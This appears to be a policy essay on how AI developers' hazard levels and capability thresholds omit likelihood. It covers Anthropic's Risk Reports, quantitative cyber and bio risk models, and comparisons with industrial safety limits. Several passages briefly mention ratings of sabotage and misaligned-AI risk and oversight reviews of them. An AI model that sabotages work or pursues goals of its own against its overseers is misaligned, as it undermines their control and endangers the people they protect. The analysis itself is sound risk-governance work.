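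### What the Risk Reports add

Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without ever prompting a response because there is no threshold that could halt development.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Most news coverage led with that change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is some early evidence that people notice small changes in a verbal rating, but the policy does not tie any particular safeguard to such a change.

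The rating for automated research stayed at "low". According to a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company appeared less sure of this rating than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

The report also disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on chats with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic described its leading models as having ASL-3 protections. An official who relied on that label would have had no reason to suspect a gap. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after this one because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

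Anthropic still writes the reports itself. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic has gone further in practice. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of the February report, it showed the reviewers five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Under version 3.2, in effect since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can request a review and must approve the reviewers.

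### When a threshold moves

Anthropic has changed its research threshold several times as its models have improved.

| Version | What counts as crossing the research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | AI R&D-4: fully automating an entry-level remote researcher's work. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Being able to fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
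| 3.1, April 2026 | Much the same, with "progress" clarified to mean overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation |

The February threshold was the one Anthropic already used to define AI R&D-5. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, two weeks after writing that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. Under the old policy, if a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on that risk voluntarily, so the public still got some of this information, but crossing AI R&D-4 no longer required Anthropic to provide it.

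Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because one year has to bring as much progress as two normal ones. Anthropic points out that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Even a doubling would not have been enough on its own to cross the July threshold.

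Under the July version, AI also doesn't meet the acceleration part of the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a third of its usual rate without AI, and AI triples it. The overall rate is then unchanged, even though AI accounts for two thirds of the progress. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate doesn't show that. The distinction is sensible, but an official might also want to know that a company had come to depend on AI for most of its research progress.

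In January 2026, a government official might have planned to call in outside experts as soon as an Anthropic model crossed the company's lower research threshold. If the plan relied on whatever threshold was in force, by July the official would not have called them in until a model could replace the entire research staff or progress doubled. The plan would have become much less cautious without anyone in government deciding that it should.

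Anthropic has also changed what it means by "catastrophic". In 2023 it used the word for harms starting at thousands of deaths. Version 3.0 uses it for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A low catastrophic risk in 2026 and a catastrophic risk in 2023 therefore refer to different harms.

When astronomers reworded the Torino scale in 2004, they didn't change the calculations, so people can still compare the level that Apophis reached that year with the level of an asteroid in 2025. Officials could get some of this consistency by recording which version of a threshold a company used and asking it to judge new models by the old wording as well. They could also copy a threshold's text into their own rules, so that a company couldn't change the rule by revising its policy. But they would then have to fix any bad wording themselves.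 If a government had copied Anthropic's upper weapons threshold in February, its rules would still have had the old wording in May, when Anthropic revised the threshold to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

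## What is lost when a level leaves out likelihood?

Suppose testers put two AI models at the same hazard level because each could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. One model is available to the public. The other is available only to its developer's staff, so an outsider would have to steal it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Public model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse per year | 100 | 2 |
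| Exposure: share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that someone who gets help carries out an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths per attack | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 50 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the expected harm, which is a hundred times higher for the public model. Both models have the same level because a tester who removed the safeguards would find the same ability in each.

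Levels can even rank a model with more expected deaths below one with fewer. Suppose a third model, also open to the public, falls just short of the capability threshold because it gives an attacker only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If its other numbers match the public model's, it can be expected to cause 5 deaths a year, ten times as many as the internal model one level above it. An official who worked down from the highest level would reach the third model last.

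Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a model's abilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. They point out that AI can help attackers succeed at each step, but it can also let them attack more often or let less skilled people join in. A test can measure how much a model helps one attacker, but not how many more people will try. Officials who have only capability tests therefore struggle to compare dangers, judge safeguards, set enforceable limits on risk or decide where to focus monitoring.

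### Comparing dangers and weighing costs

A government that wants to compare AI with floods or flu needs a common unit, such as expected deaths per year. Levels have no unit, so a level 3 ability in biology may be far more dangerous than a level 3 ability in hacking. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that companies may set their thresholds for different abilities at different amounts of risk without noticing. They would then spend too much on one danger and too little on another.

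Levels also can't be added together. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly the sum of the three. If ten companies each release a level 3 model, an official has no similar way to work out the total risk.

Leaving out likelihood also makes it hard to decide what a precaution is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves a model's expected harm, and that the government values a life at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use. For the public model, the safeguard saves 25 lives a year, worth $250 million. For the internal model, it saves a quarter of a life a year, worth $2.5 million. Requiring it for every level 3 model would be well worth the cost for the public model but not for the internal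 one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cautions that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to price, and that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. Benefits are no easier to measure than harms. Maritime regulators once used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify a death, measuring the benefit by airlines' revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

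Rough estimates can still be good enough for making decisions. The $20 million safeguard is worth its cost if a model causes more than 4 expected deaths a year, so both estimates in the example could be wrong by a factor of seven without changing either decision. But forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by much more than that.

An official may also want to know whether a company's safeguards are working. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before precautions, from residual risk, which remains afterward. If the company with the public model improved its safeguards so that only 1% of attempts got past them, expected deaths would fall from 50 a year to 5. The model's level would stay the same because its ability hadn't changed. A label for the safeguards doesn't solve this problem, because it can hide gaps like the one in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections.

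### How much risk does a level permit?

Risk thresholds state how likely and how severe a harm can be before people judge the risk unacceptable. American aviation guidance limits the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear inspectors consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require an operator to keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost far more than they are worth.

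A company that promises stronger safeguards once its model gives novices "meaningful" help hasn't said how much risk it will accept. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, complained about this in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first levels. His *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* compares policies like Anthropic's with ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. Under such standards, an organization first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it can accept. It then looks for possible dangers, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and adds precautions until the estimates fall within its limits. It also monitors the risks and reports them to the people affected.

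Campos thought the AI policies skipped the first step and went straight to particular abilities. One proposed threshold was a model that let most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why the threshold should be most of them, and whether it would be fine if only 10% could. A company can't answer without saying how much risk it accepts.

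Campos also objected to the word "unlikely". Anthropic's 2023 policy called an ASL-3 model unlikely to survive on its own in the real world, which could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If a model did survive, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. A number would help, because the event would be strong evidence of a bad estimate if the company had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, but not if it had put it at 1 in 10.

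But the numbers Campos could offer were not very reliable. They came from an informal poll of forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew, some of whom put the yearly probability of extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and as high as 5%. Experience so far is also too short to test these estimates. Anthropic has offered models with ASL-3 safeguards for about a year and a half, and even if the yearly chance of extinction were 5%, humanity would have had about a 93% chance of surviving that long.

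Campos answered that nuclear engineers had faced the same problem in the 1970s, when too few accidents had happened to show how often reactors would fail, and had estimated the probabilities anyway. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a later post from SaferAI, the first estimates were poor, but making them forced experts to publish their methods, which others could then improve. Jackson and colleagues point out that the comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI model can fail or help an attacker in ways that nobody has thought of.

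The same SaferAI post argues that a company accepts some risk whenever it sets a capability threshold, knowingly or not. It describes a typical argument about whether ASL-3 precautions are enough. One person worries about an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% with the precautions in place and finds that acceptable, because a much lower figure isn't achievable and holding back has dangers too. A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 expected deaths. Further testing would not settle this argument, because the two people disagree about how much risk to accept.

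This criticism is fair, but leaving the accepted risk unstated also has an advantage. The town council's members could vote for the same tree inspections without agreeing on how many accidents they would tolerate. This becomes a problem when a precaution gets expensive and somebody asks why the town needs it. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated limit makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. If Anthropic had published a limit in 2023, it could have explained each later change to its thresholds by showing that the risk stayed within that limit.

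A commenter on Campos's post agreed that the policies were insufficient but thought that writing them into law would make better rules easier to pass later. Europe's code of practice gives this view some support because it adds a risk estimate to the company frameworks, though California's law doesn't add one.

### Comparing AI levels with industrial limits

In 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to work out how much risk Anthropic's levels would permit. They started from limits on societal risk, the risk of a single event that kills many people. Regulators often set stricter limits for these events than for isolated deaths, partly because a disaster usually means that something has gone badly wrong with safety. Anderson-Samways and colleagues used a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues, which found that the maximum limits for events with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000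 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year.

| Where the limit applies | Maximum yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| British health and safety regulator, 1991 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same regulator, after a later revision | 1 in 100,000 |
| Transport of dangerous substances in Britain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch nuclear industry | 1 in 1 billion |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion |
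| Czech hazardous facilities | 1 in 10 billion |

Regulators often set a second limit, about a hundred times lower, below which they consider the risk broadly acceptable.

Anthropic suggested early on that at ASL-4, AI would be the main source of danger in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the danger from AI would have to equal the danger from everything else. They put the existing chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths at about 1 in 100 a year, so AI would have to add another 1 in 100 before a model reached ASL-4. That added risk is a hundred times the loosest industrial limit and a hundred million times the strictest.

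One tentative recommendation is to set ASL-4 somewhere in the range of the industrial maximums for risk and ASL-3 about a hundred times lower. If a company chose the loosest maximum, a model would reach ASL-4 at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and ASL-3 at 1 in a million. These figures describe the risk before safeguards, so a company could still release a model above them if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

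They also objected to measuring the danger from AI relative to other dangers, because those can change. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add 10% before a model reached ASL-4. If the non-AI risk fell far enough, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming any more dangerous. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

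Comparisons with earlier models create a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, including human performance, competitors' models and their own previous model. If a company accepts any new model that raises risk by no more than 10% over its predecessor, the risk can more than double over eight models, even though no single increase looks alarming.

The hundredfold gap is less certain than it looks. The 1-in-100 baseline comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who stress that their data are sparse. They counted 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states in 85 years, or about a 20% chance per year, and lowered this to 10% because many of the cases occurred during wars between great powers. They then assumed a 1% chance per year of a disaster with thousands to tens of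 thousands of deaths. They based the size of these disasters on two events, a Japanese attack in China that led to an estimated 30,000 deaths and an anthrax epidemic of disputed origin with more than 17,000 human cases, not deaths.

The same article has a formula for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. At the assumed rate of one attack a year, it implies roughly a 3% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is probably too high, because the formula treats every attack as deadly, and only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the article's data killed anyone. A company could use this one article to support either 1% or 3%.

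Industrial limits also often apply to a single site or activity, whereas the 1 in 100 for ASL-4 covers biological attacks with AI in general. If a dozen AI companies each reached the loosest industrial limit, their combined risk would be 0.12% a year. The gap would then be about eightfold instead of a hundredfold, which is still large. Anderson-Samways and colleagues were right that a company could, without anyone noticing, permit far more danger than most regulators would accept elsewhere. But industrial limits differ by a factor of a million, so an official can't simply adopt "what other industries accept" as the limit for AI.

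### Can a level fall?

The danger from a model can fall while its ability stays the same. If better vaccines and disease surveillance reduced the deaths per attack from 5,000 to 500, the public model in the first example would cause 5 expected deaths a year instead of 50. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that consider only whether an ability could cause harm may set their thresholds too strictly, because society may have strengthened its defenses or attackers may not have access to the model. Thresholds can also be too lenient. If attempts rose from 100 a year to 1,000, expected deaths would rise tenfold and the level wouldn't change.

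A level based on ability tends only to rise, because users find ways to get more out of a model and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Anthropic's 2023 policy did let a model drop a level if society's defenses improved. But under the relative definition of ASL-4, a defense that worked only against attackers without AI could have pushed a model up to ASL-4, because AI would have made up a larger share of the remaining danger.

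New evidence can also lower a level, and it ends most asteroid alerts within days or weeks. But Anthropic still had no conclusive evidence about the biological danger more than nine months after it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra quickly, but only by finding that the model had reached the top level.

A company can also keep a model at a lower level by rewording the threshold, as Anthropic did with its upper weapons threshold in 2026. Rewording the threshold doesn't make the model safer, even if the new wording is better.

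Some of this permanence is appropriate, since a stolen copy of a dangerous model stays dangerous. But it gives officials no signal to relax precautions. They could stop worrying about the asteroid 2024 YR4 four weeks after it reached level 3. If every leading model stays at a high level indefinitely, officials have to decide for themselves when a precaution is no longer worthwhile, which requires knowing whether the danger has fallen.

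### Why capability thresholds may still come first

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks but still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They want a company to first state how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which capabilities would push the risk past that limit. The company would use this estimate to help set its capability thresholds, but could depart from it if it had good reason to distrust it.

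Their main reason is that people can evaluate a model's abilities more reliably than its risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in society. A company that had to keep risk below a certain level would also have an incentive to produce a low estimate, and it could hide the bias in technical details.

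To apply this plan to the two models in the first example, suppose a regulator adopts the loosest industrial limit, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The public model gives dangerous help to ten people a year, so each of them can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack. The internal model gives such help to only one person every ten years, so that person's chance can be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the chance is in fact 1 in 1,000 for each person helped by either model, the internal model just meets its limit, while the public model exceeds its limit a hundredfold. A company that starts from a risk threshold therefore has to consider the release condition, which the shared level left out.

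No test could confirm that an attacker's chance of success was below 1 in 100,000. Testers would need to see about 300,000 attempts in a row fail to be 95% confident. The permitted chance also depends on a guess about how many people will try each year. If there could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 attempts instead of 100, it ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. An official might reasonably ask why a risk estimate too unreliable for deciding on a release is reliable enough for setting a threshold.

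The best reply is that a company can set a threshold long before it has a model to sell, when outsiders have time to challenge the estimate and the company has less reason to skew it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which Campos helped write, suggests modeling the risks and setting limits before the final training run so that this work doesn't delay a release.

The claim that abilities are easier to evaluate has held up better in cybersecurity than in biology. Published results for GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network differed far less than forecasts of catastrophe do. In biology, Anthropic couldn't settle the question even with a well-funded trial. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, before most of this evidence existed. Their ranking still looks right, but the difference in difficulty is smaller than they suggested.

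Early supporters also made a practical case for responsible scaling policies. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation, but that even preliminary ones create urgency around important protections. Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 goal supports the claim about urgency. METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* that it wanted policies that would prevent dangerous situations without being "unduly burdensome". But whether a burden is undue depends on how much danger it removes, so applying METR's standard requires some idea of how likely the danger is.

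### Precaution when nobody knows the likelihood

Another defense of hazard levels is that precautions against a severe harm are reasonable even if nobody can say how likely it is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are limited. It recommends a margin of safety and notes that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give only a very broad range, with no clear place to set a threshold.

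Uncertainty can be a reason for more caution. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts have misunderstood the problem and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the official's main estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the same argument about extinction from engineered diseases. The argument works best when the main estimate is very low. If it were 20%, the true figure could easily be higher or lower.

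The argument for precaution also doesn't show how much precaution is enough. Suppose again that an attack would kill 5,000 people and that the government values a life at $10 million, so the loss would be $50 billion. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of an attack is worth buying if the chance without it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Pausing a model's release might prevent the attack entirely but cost $5 billion a year in lost benefits, so it is worth doing only if the chance without it is above 10% a year.

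Two officials who put the yearly chance of an attack at 16% and 0.1% could both support the safeguard, but only the first could support the pause. Neither needs a precise probability to choose the safeguard, so a hazard level may be enough to justify it. To justify the pause, the first official would have to persuade the second that an attack is at least a hundred times more likely than the second believes, and the model's hazard level wouldn't help with that.

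## Can likelihood be added to the levels?

The main proposal for adding likelihood is to estimate the chance of one specific harm, assuming that people can use a model with a specific ability. For example, forecasters might estimate how much damage criminals would do to small businesses in a year if they could use a model that solves a particular hacking exercise. They would no longer have to estimate how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

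*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities: that the ability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. As with if-then commitments, once testers find the ability in a real model, only the last two probabilities are left to dispute. Wisakanto and colleagues also sort likelihoods into broad bands and combine them with severity on a ten-level scale. The Torino scale similarly combines likelihood with severity, although astronomers can calculate their probabilities.

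An official can defend a conditional estimate more easily because critics have to say which part they reject. A company might argue that there will be fewer attackers, fewer successful attacks or less damage, and crime records or test results may provide evidence on each point. The estimate also covers only about a year, so the forecaster may see it proved wrong.

Estimating likelihood still depends largely on judgment. No test of a model shows how many criminals will use it, or whether success in an exercise carries over to a real company's network. Breaking the harm into parts may help people see why they disagree, but it won't necessarily bring their estimates closer together.

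### From a test score to expected damage

Murray and colleagues divide the work into six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to cyberattacks. Siméon Campos, who had criticized Anthropic's first levels for leaving out likelihood, coauthored both papers.

| Step | What the researchers did in the cyber study |
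|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combined types of attacker, target and attack, and picked nine combinations, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states |
| 2. Break each scenario into factors | Used the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, chance of success and damage per success |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Drew on crime statistics and past incidents, and had a specialist review each scenario |
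| 4. Choose measures of AI ability | Chose two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| 5. Estimate how AI changes each factor | Asked human experts about one scenario and used an AI model to play experts for the rest |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Ran simulations to get a range for yearly damage |

Experts make the conditional forecast in step 5. They look at one of the hacking tasks and imagine a model that succeeds at it more than nine times in ten, does at least as well on easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model could develop a certain type of malware. They answer the same question for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve linking test scores to likelihoods. When a company releases a new model, an official can look up its score on the curve without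 consulting the experts again.

The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers in step 3. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and wrong figures are easier to spot for attacks that have already happened than for attacks that use a model nobody has built.

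For step 5, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock the company's files and demand payment. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert faced up to 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and revised their estimates in private. The work took weeks or months, even though the researchers saved time by skipping any factor that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

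The researchers used a program to combine the experts' estimates rather than simply averaging the nine best guesses. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure, and repeats the process many times.

Using one expert's estimates at a time matters because someone who expects many attacks may also expect more of them to succeed. Suppose one expert predicts 1,000 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, and another predicts 100 attempts with a 1% success rate. If each success costs $100,000, the first expects $10 million of damage and the second expects $100,000, for an average of about $5 million. Averaging the attempts and success rates before multiplying would give only about $3 million. The simulation also keeps their estimates separate, so an official can see that the experts disagree,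 rather than seeing a single figure that neither believes.

### How good were the experts' answers?

The nine experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and less about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Some also seemed unaware of how unusual their views were. Experts should usually give a wider range when their best guess is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

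Some experts gave odd answers. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently overlooking the latter. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if a much more capable model would make no difference. Each of the nine panelists supplies about a ninth of the simulations, so one careless answer can noticeably change the result.

Nine experts also couldn't cover nine scenarios, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. They could compare the two groups on the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as high. The simulated experts also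 sometimes estimated that a model would help criminals less if it could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too.

The other eight scenarios therefore depend on simulated experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives two reasons for trying this technique: few people know both AI and the danger in question, and consulting them is expensive. It recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process like the one used for human experts. That would make the answers more orderly, but it wouldn't explain the tenfold gap.

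In seven of the nine scenarios, the models available in 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They say the method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous losses account for much of the harm, as people who fear a catastrophe expect. It also ignores the likelihood that easier attacks would attract more attackers. And it assumes that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous abilities, so it doesn't measure how much a company's safeguards help.

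The link to test scores has also become outdated quickly. When the researchers ran their simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks. The best models now solve about 93%, which is near the end of the curve, and the experts were never asked what happens beyond it. An official would need a new panel, or at least a harder test, about a year after the first panel.

Even a rough number can be useful, because data can show that it's wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a calculation predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly crime figures don't change, the researchers know they have to revise it. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage would be consistent with almost any crime figures.

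### A dollar estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used a simpler version of this approach to estimate how much harm Claude Mythos Preview would add if the public could use it. Their formula is:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They divided cybercrime into ten types, applied the formula to each and added up the results. The total without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure comes from a separate study that combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with global spending on security. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because it includes only reported losses.

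One of the ten types is ransomware and similar attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, and that half would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed, which would add 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

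The 60% is the model's success rate on AISI's practice network, where it finished 6 of 10 attempts with no defenders present. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using values from the cyber study's ransomware scenario, and got an overall chance of 8.4%. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

The $12 billion could also be too low because it includes only the additional attempts, and existing attackers would presumably use the model too. If their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the total for this type of attack would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $132 billion, so the model would add $32 billion.

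The added harm across all ten types is $67.9 billion a year. About $50 billion of this comes from common crimes such as email fraud, which need little skill. The total would still be about $50 billion if Mythos Preview had never finished the practice network. Finishing it is the trigger for the common cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, so by their own estimate most of the harm has little to do with the threshold. Officials therefore have good reason to want an estimate of harm as well as a level. However, Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type so that they would add up to $500 billion, so the large share for common crimes is an assumption.

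The estimate also takes account of the release condition, which a level based on ability leaves out.

| Release condition | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Open public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
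| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The differences between the rows are guesses. For example, Anterola and colleagues assume, without measurements, that downloadable weights double the harm from public access and that vetting excludes nearly all low-skilled criminals but few state spies. They make a strong claim only about open public access, where the added harm is above $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines. For vetted customers, the highest figure is within a factor of two of $1 billion, and better data on how many criminals get past the checks could raise it above $1 billion.

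The $1 billion threshold comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The law applies it to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, which makes it easy to reach. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 0.2% increase adds $1 billion, and even at the lowest baseline, a 1% increase would be enough. The conclusion about public access is therefore fairly safe, but it doesn't show that a billion-dollar disaster is likely.

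The calculation also leaves out the help AI gives defenders, which Anterola and colleagues expect to be greatest against common crimes. If AI canceled out the added harm from those crimes, about $18 billion would remain. They concede they would have to argue their case again if AI also stopped skilled intruders.

Officials could get more use out of the calculation by starting with a limit on harm and working out how much access would keep within it. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open public access gives them. That target ranges from about 0.7% to 7% depending on the cost of cybercrime. An auditor could then measure how often people pass the identity checks with false documents or get around the filters, and compare the results with the target. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to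 inform thresholds, not to determine releases, and Anterola and colleagues present their calculation the same way.

### Biology has no attack record

Anterola and colleagues gave the same formula for biological weapons, with deaths in place of dollars, but did not put numbers in it. They could compare each part of the formula with some kind of record for cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical.

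Multiplication also makes the overall chance very sensitive to the hardest part of an attack. Suppose an attacker must succeed at two steps, with chances of 20% and 0.1%. A model that raises the 20% to 80% looks impressive on a test, but the overall chance only rises from 0.02% to 0.08%. If the model instead raised the 0.1% to 10%, the overall chance would be 2%. Most existing tests measure the kinds of knowledge that models have already mastered, so high scores on them may have little bearing on the overall chance.

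If experts eventually supply the estimates that Anterola and colleagues want for a biological threshold, a computer would combine them in simulations, as in the cyber study. The threshold would apply if, for example, at least a tenth of the simulations showed an attacker's chance of success more than doubling. This would build likelihood into the level and make it cautious. But a doubling could take the chance from one in a billion to two in a billion, or from 10% to 20%, so an official would still need to know the original chance.

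In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute had already asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They did not have to estimate each part of an attack separately.

| Condition | Median specialist's estimate of the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| The situation at the time | 0.3% |
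| AI matches a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An official can use these three numbers to judge whether the safeguards are worth their cost. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards would prevent about 1,100 of them. If the government values a life at $10 million, the safeguards are worth roughly $11 billion a year. Even if the specialists were ten times too pessimistic, a safeguard program costing $1 billion a year would still be worthwhile.

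The study also shows why the condition is useful. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach this score only after 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done so in 2025. An ordinary forecast of the danger by 2030 would have been badly out of date when it was published. The 1.5% estimate remained usable because it was conditional on AI having the ability. Still, specialists who misjudged the speed of AI progress by at least five years may also have misjudged its effects.

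Nobody will be able to check the 1.5% annual figure soon. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if that figure is correct and 97% if the true figure is 0.3%, so ten years without one would hardly help an official choose between the two.

### What does "very low" mean?

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe likelihood in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

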